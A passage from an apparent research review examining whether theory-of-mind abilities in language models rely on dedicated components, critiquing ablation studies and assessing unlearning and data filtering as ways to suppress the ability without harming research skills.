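Without the visibility sentences, the restaurant story is close to an entity-tracking task. The model stores a drink under two labels, one for a character and one for a container, and later uses them to look it up. None of these steps represents Bob as a person with a point of view, and the same algorithm could identify which drink is in the bottle on shelf one.

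Earlier research had found the same components in tasks that don't involve beliefs. Prakash and colleagues took the idea of order labels from work by Dai and colleagues on how models attach attributes to entities. Some of Prakash's team had also shown that Llama models track which object is in which box with a small set of attention heads that use the object's position in the text. The visibility lookback is the mechanism most likely to be specific to reasoning about minds, but it too may be a general way of handling sentences that give one thing access to another. A control story could test this by replacing Bob and Carla with two databases, one of which copies the other's records, but Prakash and colleagues did not run one.

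The false-photograph task provides a more direct test. Sahin (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, used matched belief and photograph stories with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Prakash and colleagues had also studied. Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracked whether an initial representation still matched the world. Patching showed that these heads affected the answer in both kinds of story. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer, much as the answer lookback does. Sahin concludes that the model reuses a general mechanism for detecting mismatches with reality, rather than having memorised the standard story or developed machinery specifically for minds.

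This undergraduate thesis in cognitive science at Dartmouth College covers one model, and its abstract gives no head counts or effect sizes. It supports the claim that the same heads matter for both tasks, but not that they matter equally. Perner and Leekam's objection also applies, since an old photograph is out of date but not wrong. Heads that only registered that the scene had changed would be useful for both stories. A story about a signpost pointing the wrong way would better test whether the heads respond to misrepresentation.

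In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) identified heads for both theory of mind and entity tracking in Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. They wanted to train smaller models to imitate a larger model's internal workings. To find the theory of mind heads, they replaced each head's output with its average value and picked the heads whose replacement hurt performance most. They then kept these heads working and set all the others to their averages.

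| Task and model | Whole model | Selected heads only | Random heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 78% | 2% |
| Entity tracking, Llama 3 8B trained on arithmetic | 85% | 81% | 2% |

The selected heads are therefore nearly sufficient for each task, at least with the rest of the network in place. Wadhwa and colleagues don't report how many heads the two sets have in common, so we can't tell whether the tasks share components. They also don't report whether the theory of mind heads are needed for anything else.

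Wadhwa and colleagues say they used the stories from Prakash and colleagues, but the two groups' scores are also hard to reconcile. Prakash and colleagues measured 35% for Llama 3 8B Instruct without visibility sentences and 9% with them, so the groups must have differed in their prompts, scoring or selection of stories. The heads may belong to a circuit for an easier task.

### Choosing between belief and reality

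The restaurant stories never require the model to choose between what a character believes and what is true. Steele and colleagues studied this choice with their texts about Anna, who believes her red cup is blue. The directions that hold the colour are used for questions about both her belief and the cup's real colour. Directions trained on one kind of question had 87 to 95% of their full effect on the other.

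The questions differ in a separate set of directions at the end of each question, which the researchers call a router. To test whether the router selects a perspective or carries a colour, they patched it in from a text about another object in another colour, such as one saying that someone believes a hat is green. If the router carried a colour, the answer about the cup would become "green". Instead, patching in a belief router made the model answer with Anna's believed colour, blue, and patching in a reality router made it answer "red". Both worked in every case, in models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. Using one router in place of the other produced at most 28% of the proper effect.

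The researchers then removed the router directions without patching anything in, to check whether the model uses them in normal processing. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, removing the belief router cut correct answers about belief from 96% to 0% and shifted the model towards the real colour. Removing the reality router cut correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a mismatched router or random directions had almost no effect.

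This is the best evidence for a small component that separates belief from reality, added to storage that the two share. But it covers only simple sentences with colours or materials as answers, and most of the models needed solved examples before they could answer reliably. The text also states Anna's belief, whereas the Sally story tests whether a model can infer a belief from what a character has seen. For inferred beliefs, Steele and colleagues found that altering who saw what changed the answer in about 99% of cases, but they did not locate the components responsible.

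The router may not be specific to minds either. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, report that directions trained to control one kind of non-actual context also control others. These contexts include beliefs, fiction, other times and counterfactuals (what would have been the case). The directions had a much larger effect than random ones in three model families. A model might therefore use much the same machinery for "Anna believes the cup is blue", "in the painting the cup is blue" and "if Anna had painted it, the cup would be blue".

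*Mechanist* (2026) provides evidence for the other side. It describes an AI system for studying how models work. The system found separate attention heads for using the model's own knowledge and for using beliefs it attributes to someone else. Amplifying one group or the other steered the model towards the kind of answer the question needed. Failures of the attributed-belief heads resembled a familiar human error, in which people let their own knowledge override what they know of another person's belief. But the same heads might also separate fact from fiction. To show that they are specific to minds, researchers would have to find that they matter for tracking Sally's belief but not for tracking the content of a photograph, a misleading signpost or a novel.

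### What removing the machinery would damage

If belief tracking reuses general machinery, removing that machinery should also harm other abilities that an AI research assistant needs. A model without the binding lookback would lose track of what Bob believes about the bottle, and might also lose track of which sample received which dose, or which variable in a program holds which value. A model without Sahin's mismatch heads might fail to notice that a colleague's results table no longer matches the data. If Steele and colleagues are right about the shared router, removing it could damage reasoning about what an experiment would have shown if a hypothesis were false.

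The argument has a gap, however, because two tasks can use the same algorithm without using the same components. Llama-3-70B-Instruct seems to follow the same steps in the restaurant stories and in BigToM, but it represents the information along different directions. The same could therefore be true of belief stories and stories about objects in boxes, and an engineer might then be able to disable the lookback for one and keep it for the other. Researchers could test this by patching the directions that carry order labels in belief stories into the box stories. If the patches work, the tasks share components as well as an algorithm. Researchers would still have to switch those components off to measure how much entity tracking suffers.

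There may also be a small step that is specific to minds, even if the storage and retrieval are shared. It is most likely the step from what a character could see to what the character believes. If only that step were removed, the model could still report where the marble was, where it is now, and that Sally was out of the room, but it would answer "the box" when asked where she will look. Selective suppression would aim for this result.

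Such a layer would be easier to remove without side effects, but the removal might be easier to circumvent. The model would still have everything needed to work out Sally's belief. A user could ask where the marble was when Sally last saw it and get the answer "the basket", because that question is about events and requires no concept of belief. A model that writes out its reasoning might generate the same question without a user's help. Developers might therefore have to choose between removing a small component that the model can do without and removing shared mechanisms that it needs for research.

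## Disabling the components that support the ability

Prakash and colleagues traced the lookbacks that a model uses to answer belief questions, but they did not measure which other abilities the model would lose without them. Researchers can measure this by ablation, which means disabling components and testing the model again. If theory of mind depends on components that other abilities don't use, disabling those components should sharply lower belief scores and leave other scores nearly unchanged.

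### What a selective ablation has to show

Almost any damage to a model lowers some scores more than others, so a large drop in theory of mind with small drops elsewhere doesn't by itself show selective suppression. Researchers also need a control ablation, which switches off the same number of components, chosen at random or because they seem irrelevant.

Suppose, with invented figures, that switching off the chosen components costs a model 20 points on belief stories and 8 on mathematics. This looks selective. But switching off the same number of random components costs it 18 points on belief stories and 7 on mathematics. The belief stories are simply more fragile, and the loss that is specific both to the chosen components and to beliefs is only

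(20 − 18) − (8 − 7) = 1 point.

The control should also change the model about as much as the main ablation does. Switching off nearly inactive components hardly alters a model, so almost any other ablation will look damaging by comparison.

To check for wider damage, researchers often use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. A large rise is clear evidence of general damage, but a small rise is weak evidence that other skills survived, because most tokens in ordinary text require no difficult reasoning. If one token in a thousand depended on some skill, such as checking a proof, and the model's probability for each such token fell by a factor of 100, perplexity would rise by less than 0.5% (100^(1/1000) ≈ 1.005).

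*Mechanist*, a study that an AI system largely ran by itself, sets numerical thresholds for these requirements. An ability counts as localised in a set of attention heads only if switching them off lowers the target score by at least 30 points. The drop must also exceed the average drop from 20 random sets of heads by two standard deviations. Two related scores may fall by no more than 10 points, and perplexity may rise by no more than 5%. The exact limits are arbitrary, but they provide a common standard for judging other ablations.

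### Parameters that belief stories depend on

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for a very small set of parameters that a model needs to handle stories about characters' beliefs. A later version appeared under a new title in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work.

They wrote new stories in the format of Kosinski's revised tasks and estimated how much a small change to each parameter would raise the model's loss. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the right final word. In a well-trained model, small changes have almost no first-order effect on the loss, so it rises by roughly

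Δ*L* ≈ ½ Σ *F*ⱼ *δ*ⱼ²

where *δ*ⱼ is the change to parameter *j*. To get *F*ⱼ, the researchers calculated how steeply the loss on each story changes with that parameter, squared the result and averaged it over the stories. These values form the diagonal of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix. The formula ignores interactions between parameters and holds only for small changes, so it gives a rough ranking that experiments then have to confirm.

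Wu and colleagues marked the parameters with the highest *F*ⱼ in each of the model's weight matrices. Changing these lowered the belief scores but also raised perplexity significantly, so many of them evidently supported language in general. The researchers then repeated the calculation on C4, a large collection of web text, and unmarked every parameter that also ranked highly there. They set each remaining marked parameter to the average of the unmarked ones in its matrix.

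The researchers marked tiny sets of parameters, trying 25 sizes from 0.0002% to 0.005% of each matrix before the subtraction. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.001% is about 80,000.

They tested 15 models on Kosinski's stories. The table shows the percentage correct before and after the change for four of them. "Belief matches reality" is the average for two kinds of control story, those where the label is correct and those where nobody moves the object.

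| Model | All stories | False belief | Belief matches reality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.69 → 49.00 | 57.0 → 26.0 | 73.3 → 66.5 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.56 → 50.94 | 57.3 → 53.0 | 70.8 → 60.5 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.88 → 43.44 | 48.8 → 18.8 | 68.8 → 52.5 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.81 → 63.44 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 55.5 → 65.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

Changing the same share of parameters at random had almost no effect, so the marked parameters clearly matter. Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, a news report on the published version, takes this result as a sign that they have a specialised function, but the results on the control stories make this doubtful. A model that had lost only the ability to track other people's beliefs could still get these "belief matches reality" stories right by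 naming the true state of affairs. Yet Qwen2.5-7B lost 16 points on them, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 10, more than twice its loss on the false-belief stories.

Llama-3-8B comes closer to a selective result, losing 31 points on false belief and 7 on these controls, but its perplexity rose by 21%. Wu and colleagues call the perplexity changes marginal, which is hard to accept for a rise that large.

None of the 15 models meets the limits in *Mechanist*. The largest drop in the overall average was 23 points, in Qwen2.5-7B. Three models lost at least 30 points on the false-belief stories alone, but their perplexity rose by 16 to 21%. Among the models that use the same kind of position encoding as Llama, only four had a perplexity increase of less than 5%, and those four lost 8 to 10 points on the overall average.

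### How the parameters were chosen

Wu and colleagues chose the parameters in a way that made an effect specific to belief less likely. In their examples, each training story comes with two sentences to complete, one about where the object is and one about where the character will look for it. If the calculation used both sentences, it would also have marked parameters that help a model retrieve any location from a short story. Subtracting the parameters needed for web text would not reliably remove these, because ordinary prose seldom depends so heavily on remembering where an object was put. Subtracting the parameters needed for factual questions about the same stories would isolate belief better.

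The researchers also chose which of the 25 sizes to report by picking the one that lowered the theory-of-mind average most, using the same test scores that they report. The lowest of 25 noisy measurements tends to be low even if nothing has changed. If each average had a random error of about 2 points and the errors were independent, we would expect the lowest to fall about 4 points below the true value. The actual bias is probably smaller, since sets of similar size share most of their parameters. It can't explain a drop of 23 points, but it could account for a good part of the 6 to 10 point drops in six of the models. Choosing the size on one half of the stories and reporting scores on the other half would remove the bias.

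Disabling these components raised some false-belief scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 87.5% to 96% on the false-belief version of the unexpected-contents stories, but fell from 41% to 17% on the version where the character opens the container and looks inside. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 18.5% to 54.5% on the false-belief version and fell from 77% to 40% on the version where someone tells the character the truth.

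Both models seem to have become more likely to answer with the label, regardless of what the character knew. Even at the most damaging setting the researchers found for the Qwen model, its overall average fell only from 38.25% to 38.13%. Their statement that theory of mind declined substantially in all the models is therefore too strong.

### Damage to the reading of word order

The change also affected abilities that have little to do with beliefs. Wu and colleagues asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens word for word. Most of the altered models did significantly worse than the originals, especially on long passages. They did worse even though the scoring was lenient, counting how many of the original tokens appeared in the answer in any order.

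Most models also did worse on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. The preprint shows these results only in charts, so we can't compare the drop precisely with the drop in theory of mind. Scores fell most in business ethics, logical fallacies and moral scenarios, while those in high school mathematics and global facts fell less or even improved. Wu and colleagues consider the subjects with the largest drops closer to theory of mind. This is plausible for moral scenarios, but spotting logical fallacies doesn't obviously involve anyone's beliefs, and a research assistant needs that skill too.

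The researchers trace the damage to the way these models encode word order. All the models except Jamba use a method called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. RoPE takes the lists *q* and *k* that an attention head compares, divides each into pairs of numbers and rotates pair *m* of the word at position *p* by the angle

*θ* = *p* · *b*^(−2*m*/*d*)

where *d* is the length of the list and *b* is a large constant. When the head multiplies *q* by *k*, only the difference between the two rotations matters, so the result depends on how far apart the words are. Low-numbered pairs rotate quickly from one word to the next and high-numbered ones slowly. If *b* is 50,000, as in the paper's formula, and *d* is 128, pair 0 makes a full turn about every 6 tokens. Pair 40 takes about 5,400, so it hardly turns at all over a short story.

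In models that use RoPE, the largest activations occur at a few of these rotation speeds, and the marked parameters cluster at the same speeds. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, for example, both are concentrated around pairs 39 and 40.

Changing these parameters also disrupts attention sinks. Most attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text, which absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The share depends partly on the angle between *q* and the first token's *k*. More than 30% of the sinks in layer 10 shifted. At the positions where sinks shifted, Wu and colleagues found that this angle had grown from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, which weakens the match between them. When they gave Llama-3-8B the opening lines of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, one head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

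A disturbance like this affects how a model processes any text. It would explain why the altered models were worse at copying passages and made mistakes in stories where the character's belief was true. Petrova also reports that the researchers acknowledge testing mainly false-belief tasks. They don't know whether the same parameters matter for detecting irony or a faux pas.

None of the 25 sizes lowered Jamba's theory-of-mind score. Wu and colleagues conclude that models without RoPE must store and process the ability differently. But Jamba is a single model, and it differs from the others in more than its position encoding, since much of it consists of another type of layer, called Mamba. The result does show that a model without RoPE can do as well as the others on these stories. Disrupting RoPE would therefore damage a way of processing stories that belief reasoning does not always require.

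### Units that respond to questions about minds

Tsvilodub and colleagues correlated the scores of 48 models and ablated 20 of them, from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families. They chose what to remove based on activations instead of parameters, using a method from brain imaging that compares activations on items about minds with activations on control items.

One of their pairs uses a game in which Nora has 20 euros to divide. She means to offer Ben half, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes (that Nora is trying to cheat him), and the control question is how many euros he ends up with. Both items use the same story, so any consistent difference in the model's activations must come from the question and its answer options.

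The researchers compared each unit, meaning one number in a layer's output, across the target and control items. For items that don't come in matched pairs, they used the statistic

*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *x̄* is the unit's average activation on each set of items, *s*² is the variance and *n* is the number of items. A value far from zero, in either direction, means that the unit separates the two sets well. They set the units with the most extreme values to zero, up to 1% of all the units in the model. For the control ablation, they zeroed the same number of units with values close to zero.

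They repeated this with four sets of items, about false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral responsibility. Combining the sets in different ways gave eight methods of selecting units. The table shows the results averaged over all the models and methods.

| Comparison | Estimated loss (95% interval) | Approximate loss from an accuracy of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, compared with the intact model | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 6.1 points |
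| Theory of mind, compared with the control ablation | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 1.4 points |
| Pragmatics, compared with the intact model | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 7.4 points |
| Pragmatics, compared with the control ablation | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 1.7 points |
| Grammar and simple inference, compared with the intact model | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | 3.2 points |

The estimates come from a beta regression, a statistical model for scores between 0 and 1. By default, the software that the researchers used expresses such estimates in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An accuracy of 60% has log-odds of 0.405. Subtracting an estimate of 0.25 leaves 0.155, which corresponds to an accuracy of 54%, a drop of 6 points rather than 25. The last column assumes that the researchers kept this default.

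When the researchers zeroed control units that hardly distinguished the two kinds of question, theory of mind performance fell by about 0.19, compared with 0.25 in the main ablation. So about three-quarters of the loss had little to do with how the units respond to questions about minds. Some of it may come from using zero as the replacement. If a unit's value is normally far from zero, zeroing it gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training, whatever the unit represents. Wadhwa and colleagues avoided this by replacing each head's output with its average.

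The remaining effect is small but probably real, since both intervals for the comparison with the control ablation exclude zero. But it appeared clearly only for units chosen with the false-belief and economic-game items. The units chosen for communicative intentions, which we might expect to matter most for pragmatics, did no more damage than the control ablation, a result Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

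The ablation caused no credible loss in grammar and simple inference, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that these were unharmed. Its interval extends to a loss of 0.35, which would be larger than the one in theory of mind. In a direct comparison, the loss in pragmatics was 0.17 greater than the loss on the language tests, but the interval, from −0.07 to 0.41, includes zero.

In the selected models tested, the ablation impaired entity tracking about as much as theory of mind. It affected the other tests, including one of analogies, less consistently. This suggests that the belief questions and the entity-tracking questions rely on some of the same units, so removing them would also make an assistant worse at remembering which sample is in which tube.

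AlKhamissi and colleagues had earlier applied the method to a much smaller set of belief stories and, according to Tsvilodub and colleagues, found no strong evidence that theory of mind was localised. The two results are compatible, because an effect of one or two points beyond the control would be hard to detect with few stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues used 1,400 items, which GPT-5 wrote on the model of materials from brain-imaging studies. They also found no reliable difference between small and large models in how much the ablation reduced performance, so their data show no sign that the components separate as models grow.

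### One attention head in a small model

The cleanest ablation comes from *Mechanist*, whose AI system found separate attention heads for a model's own knowledge and for beliefs it attributes to someone else. The system worked mainly with Pythia-1B, a base model with a billion parameters. In one example, the prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. The model then completes either "In reality, the final is held in" or "James thinks the final is held in". The system checked which place the model assigned a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

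The system chose the attention heads by calculating Fisher information much as Wu and colleagues did, but adding up the values within each head. It left out heads that also ranked highly for plain factual questions. The table shows the results of setting the chosen heads to zero.

| Heads switched off | "James thinks" correct | "In reality" correct | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% | 7.96 |
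| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% | 8.05 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% | 8.23 |

Switching off the head in layer 4 cut the score on questions about James's belief by 52 points. The score on questions about reality fell by 7 points and perplexity rose by 1%, both within the study's limits. Switching off random heads or random parameters made little difference.

Ablating the three heads in later layers had the opposite effect, ruining the reality answers and sparing the belief answers. This makes the result more convincing, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both effects. If only the belief answers had suffered, the belief question might have been the harder of the two and therefore the first to suffer from any damage. Psychologists look for this pattern, called a double dissociation, in patients with brain injuries.

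The score of 34% suggests that the model usually answers from its own knowledge, but that the sentence about James still influences it. Random guessing would have brought the score towards 50%. A model that answered only from its own knowledge would score about 7%, because Pythia-1B gets 93% of the facts right when the prompt doesn't mention anyone's belief.

### What the head in Pythia-1B might do

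The prompt contains James's belief, so the model only has to repeat it, whereas it would have to infer Sally's. Rivière and colleagues found that Pythia models performed at chance on stories where the belief has to be inferred, even at 12 billion parameters. The head in layer 4 therefore probably does not contribute the ability that the Sally story measures, since there is no evidence that Pythia-1B has that ability.

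The head might only help the model copy. "James believes the final is held in Los Angeles" is followed by "James thinks the final is held in", so a head that repeated whatever followed the same words earlier would produce the right answer. The results don't fit a head that responds only to the words "the final is held in". The reality question repeats those words too, so such a head would also pull the model towards Los Angeles there, and switching it off should have improved the answers about reality, but they got slightly worse. The head could still depend on the repeated name, which appears only in the belief question. The prompts about Mary and those with "I" in place of a name don't rule this out, because they repeat the subject in the same way.

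A control prompt could show whether a head tracks attributed beliefs or repeats what a source says. In this prompt, a poster gives the final's location as Los Angeles, and the model has to complete "According to the poster, the final is held in". Disabling a head for attributed beliefs should make no difference, while disabling a head for repeating a source should matter as much as before. Steele and colleagues found that directions controlling answers about beliefs also control answers about fiction and other times, so it would not be surprising if disabling the head mattered here too.

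The system found comparable heads in other models, including Pythia-2.8B, OLMo-7B and three small Qwen2.5 models. In each case, one head was enough for attributed belief. The heads that protect factual answers were more spread out in larger models, and the system had to select 25 of them in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. Strengthening the relevant heads, the opposite of ablation, improved answers by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. The gains may have shrunk because the larger models had fewer errors to correct, or because single heads matter less in them.

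The task's relation to other belief tests is also unclear. In a multiple-choice stress test of the same distinction, GPT-5.4 reported the attributed belief only 49% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%. Both are far more capable than Pythia-1B, which scored 86% on the simpler version. A low score on such questions may therefore depend more on how a model interprets the question than on whether it can track another person's belief.

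The experiments also need independent checking because an AI system designed and ran them. In the paper's own evaluation, human experts gave the system 83% for experimental design and 92% for execution when it tried to reproduce the claims of 16 published studies. Those scores are good, and higher than those of the two other AI systems compared, but they leave room for mistakes in any particular experiment. The paper also reports two different scores for attributed belief in the intact Pythia-1B, 86% in one place and 83% in another.

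### Why the clean result may not scale

The three studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference produced the clean result. That result came from a small model, Pythia-1B, on a narrow task, and the researchers removed a whole head instead of scattered units or parameters. The breadth of the task probably matters most. Completing "James thinks the final is held in" requires one retrieval, and a single head can plausibly do much of that. Tsvilodub and colleagues drew their theory of mind questions from 22 sets that cover beliefs, emotions, social blunders and intentions, and a model has to read a story to answer any of them. A small group of components is unlikely to handle all of this and nothing else.

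Tsvilodub and colleagues saw no reliable change with model size, which also gives some reason to doubt that size is the main difference. But in every model, their ablation had so little effect beyond that of the control that a change would have been hard to see.

A direct comparison is feasible because all three studies used Qwen2.5 models. Researchers could switch off the attributed-belief head that the AI system found in Qwen2.5-3B, then run Kosinski's stories with all their controls and factual questions about the same stories. If only the false-belief scores fell, that would mean the head supports inferred beliefs as well as stated ones, and selective suppression would look much more practical. If nothing changed, the head would be of little use to a developer worried about manipulation, because people rarely state their beliefs just before someone deceives them.

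None of the studies measured research skill. Wu and colleagues came closest with MMLU, but its multiple-choice questions mostly test knowledge that a student could look up. Research also requires planning experiments, finding errors in code and noticing when a result contradicts the hypothesis. An ablation that left MMLU and perplexity intact could still damage any of these skills. If it lowered the success rate of each step in a research task from 99% to 97%, a short test would hardly show the difference, but the chance of completing 50 steps without an error would fall from about 61% to 22%.

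## Suppressing the ability through training

Besides removing components from a finished model (ablation), developers could try to suppress theory of mind through training in three ways. They can train a model not to display the ability, for example by having it decline to say what a person believes. They can train a model to lose the ability (unlearning). Or they can leave the relevant text out of pretraining so that the model never acquires the ability (data filtering).

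No published study appears to have removed theory of mind from a model, through unlearning or data filtering, and then measured the model's skill at mathematics, coding or research. The closest evidence comes from a study of how models talk about minds and from attempts to remove other knowledge or abilities, such as medical knowledge or multiplication.

### Talking about minds and reasoning about them

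Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, studied a side effect of safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. They asked three small models, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2, to rate from 0 to 10 the extent to which various things have minds. They then reversed the effect of safety training inside the models and asked again.

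The models' average rating of themselves rose from 2.17 to 4.77, and of animals from 4.04 to 5.59. Safety training had therefore lowered both, although developers presumably did not want to change what models say about animals. The rating of humans did not change significantly.

After the reversal, theory of mind scores stayed about the same. The models scored 1.43 percentage points lower on the nested-belief test by Street and colleagues (p = .539) and 0.17 points higher on Hi-ToM (p = .866). Neither difference was statistically significant. Their score on a subset of MMLU did not change.

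So a model can become much less likely to attribute minds without becoming noticeably worse at working out what people believe. Training a model to answer "I can't know what Sam thinks" might change only its answers, not its ability to work out what Sam thinks.

But the tests could have missed a modest change. The nested-belief test has 70 statements about mental states, so 1.43 points is one statement per model. A simple rule about locations solves most of Hi-ToM. Safety training also did not change the rating of human minds, which are the minds the tests cover.

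Kim and colleagues add that when they began the study, all the models they examined got worse at theory of mind when claims of self-consciousness were suppressed. They say this changed with each new release, and they call the change an engineering accomplishment. They give no figures for the older models, but if they are right, whether suppressing these claims harms theory of mind depends on how developers carry out the training.

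### What unlearning removes and what it damages

Unlearning needs two sets of examples, a forget set that shows what the model should lose and a retain set that shows what it should keep. Training then minimises a combined loss:

*L* = *L*(forget) + *λ* *L*(retain)

The first term is low when the model does badly on the forget set or declines to answer. The second is low when the model still does well on the retain set, and *λ* sets the weight of this second term.

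Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to remove one famous algorithm at a time from three models. They rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm, and used code and mathematics as the retain set. The table gives averages over 20 algorithms. The coding problems come from LiveCodeBench and the mathematics problems from a 2025 competition.

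| Model | Answers that revealed nothing | Coding, before → after | Mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 96% | 55.2 → 49.6 | 81.3 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 94% | 35.1 → 36.3 | 47.4 → 44.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 90% | 71.8 → 65.8 | 82.2 → 68.0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the remaining performance as substantial, which is fair for the Qwen models. But Gemma lost 14 points in mathematics on average, and 37 points when the target was the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which some programs use to decompress files. Competition mathematics hardly requires that algorithm, so the training itself probably caused much of the loss. Theory of mind is a far broader target than one algorithm, so suppressing it may do more damage.

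Other work suggests that reasoning models are especially easy to damage. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that common methods often impair reasoning and still leave the unwanted content in the model's written steps. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) describes models that no longer write coherent steps or finish their reasoning properly. Its remedy detects a leak as the model writes and redirects the sentences that follow. This preserves reasoning much better, but it controls what the model writes, so the underlying information may still be in the model.

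A model that reasons well might also rebuild what it has lost. Zhao and colleagues tested this with programming problems that called for the unlearned algorithm. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models ever succeeded without hints. Simple algorithms often came back. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, in 96% of attempts. With step-by-step hints, Qwen and Gemma each recovered all 20 at least once. Some of these successes may have come from leftover memory, because unlearning doesn't guarantee complete removal.

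The step from what Sally saw to what she believes is simple too, so a model might rebuild it just as easily.

### Whether the ability comes back

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried to remove a skill instead of a body of facts. They trained a small model on arithmetic and wanted it to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For comparison, they trained a second model that never saw multiplication or division.

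They then trained the first model to imitate the second until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models further on multiplication and division, the first learned much faster. Its parameters had evidently kept something useful that no longer showed in its answers. A developer could therefore have a model that fails every belief question, as a model without theory of mind would, and still see the ability return after a little training.

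When Lee and colleagues trained a new network with random parameters to imitate the same outputs, it relearned multiplication about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. The approach also helped when the network imitated a model that had been through ordinary unlearning. A version that needs less computation starts from a partly scrambled copy instead of random parameters. It matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computation.

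Theory of mind could be harder to remove this way. The new network learns from everything the old one predicts. If the old network still predicts ordinary stories and conversations well, its predictions reflect what the characters know, and the new network could learn to track beliefs from them.

*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark, found that further training, even on harmless data, partly reversed unlearning, and reversed more of it when the data overlapped with the removed material. Any developer who later trained a research assistant on conversations with users would be giving it such data. Newer methods resist this reversal better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports one that left models with less of the removed knowledge after retraining, in tests on biology and cybersecurity, though the models still recovered some of it.

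### Leaving text out of pretraining

Data filtering has the best record so far. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two blocklisted terms.

The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no noticeable loss on MMLU subjects outside biology, on physical common sense or on two tests of predicting how a passage continues. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards, applied after pretraining, typically failed within several hundred steps.

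Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly below normal in biology and at normal levels in other subjects. A model that had unlearned medicine needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to relearn it as the model trained without the medical tokens needed to learn it.

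Neither study measured research skill, and the models were too weak to do research. The studies do show that a model can lack knowledge of one subject while performing normally on others, and that this gap is fairly durable.

### Why beliefs are harder to separate than biology

Documents about biology contain recognisable words that a filter can look for, but beliefs and intentions appear throughout fiction, dialogue, news and instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that one sentence in 50 gives a model practice at tracking what someone believes, and that such sentences occur at random. If every document were 50 sentences long, about 64% would contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), so a filter that dropped those documents would discard most of the training text.

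Removing single tokens would waste less data, but someone would have to decide which ones to remove. "Sally looked in the basket" contains no word for a mental state, yet a model predicts "basket" better if it has tracked what she saw. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text contributes to an ability without mentioning the topic. They also note that GPT-2, trained on English documents, learned some French from the short quotations in them. A model might similarly learn about beliefs from fragments that a filter missed.

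One older result also suggests that no single kind of text is responsible for social understanding. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) used unlearning to remove the influence of different sources, then tested the model on SocialIQa, the questions about people's motives and reactions, among other tests. The model scored 43.3% after unlearning books, 43.9% after unlearning scientific papers and 41.4% after unlearning code in the language C. If fiction were the main source of social understanding, unlearning books should have lowered the score far more than unlearning C. But guessing earns 33% on this test, so the score of a model this weak had little room to fall.

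Belief questions also differ from biology questions because a story like Sally's states every fact the reader needs. Filtering facts out of a model's training data does little to stop it from reasoning about facts in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Theory of mind is a skill, so it fits neither description neatly, but it surely doesn't come from a small share of documents. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the same concern about unlearning. If the examples a model should forget can't be separated from those it should retain, unlearning may damage what should be retained, and training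 on the retained examples may bring back what should be forgotten.

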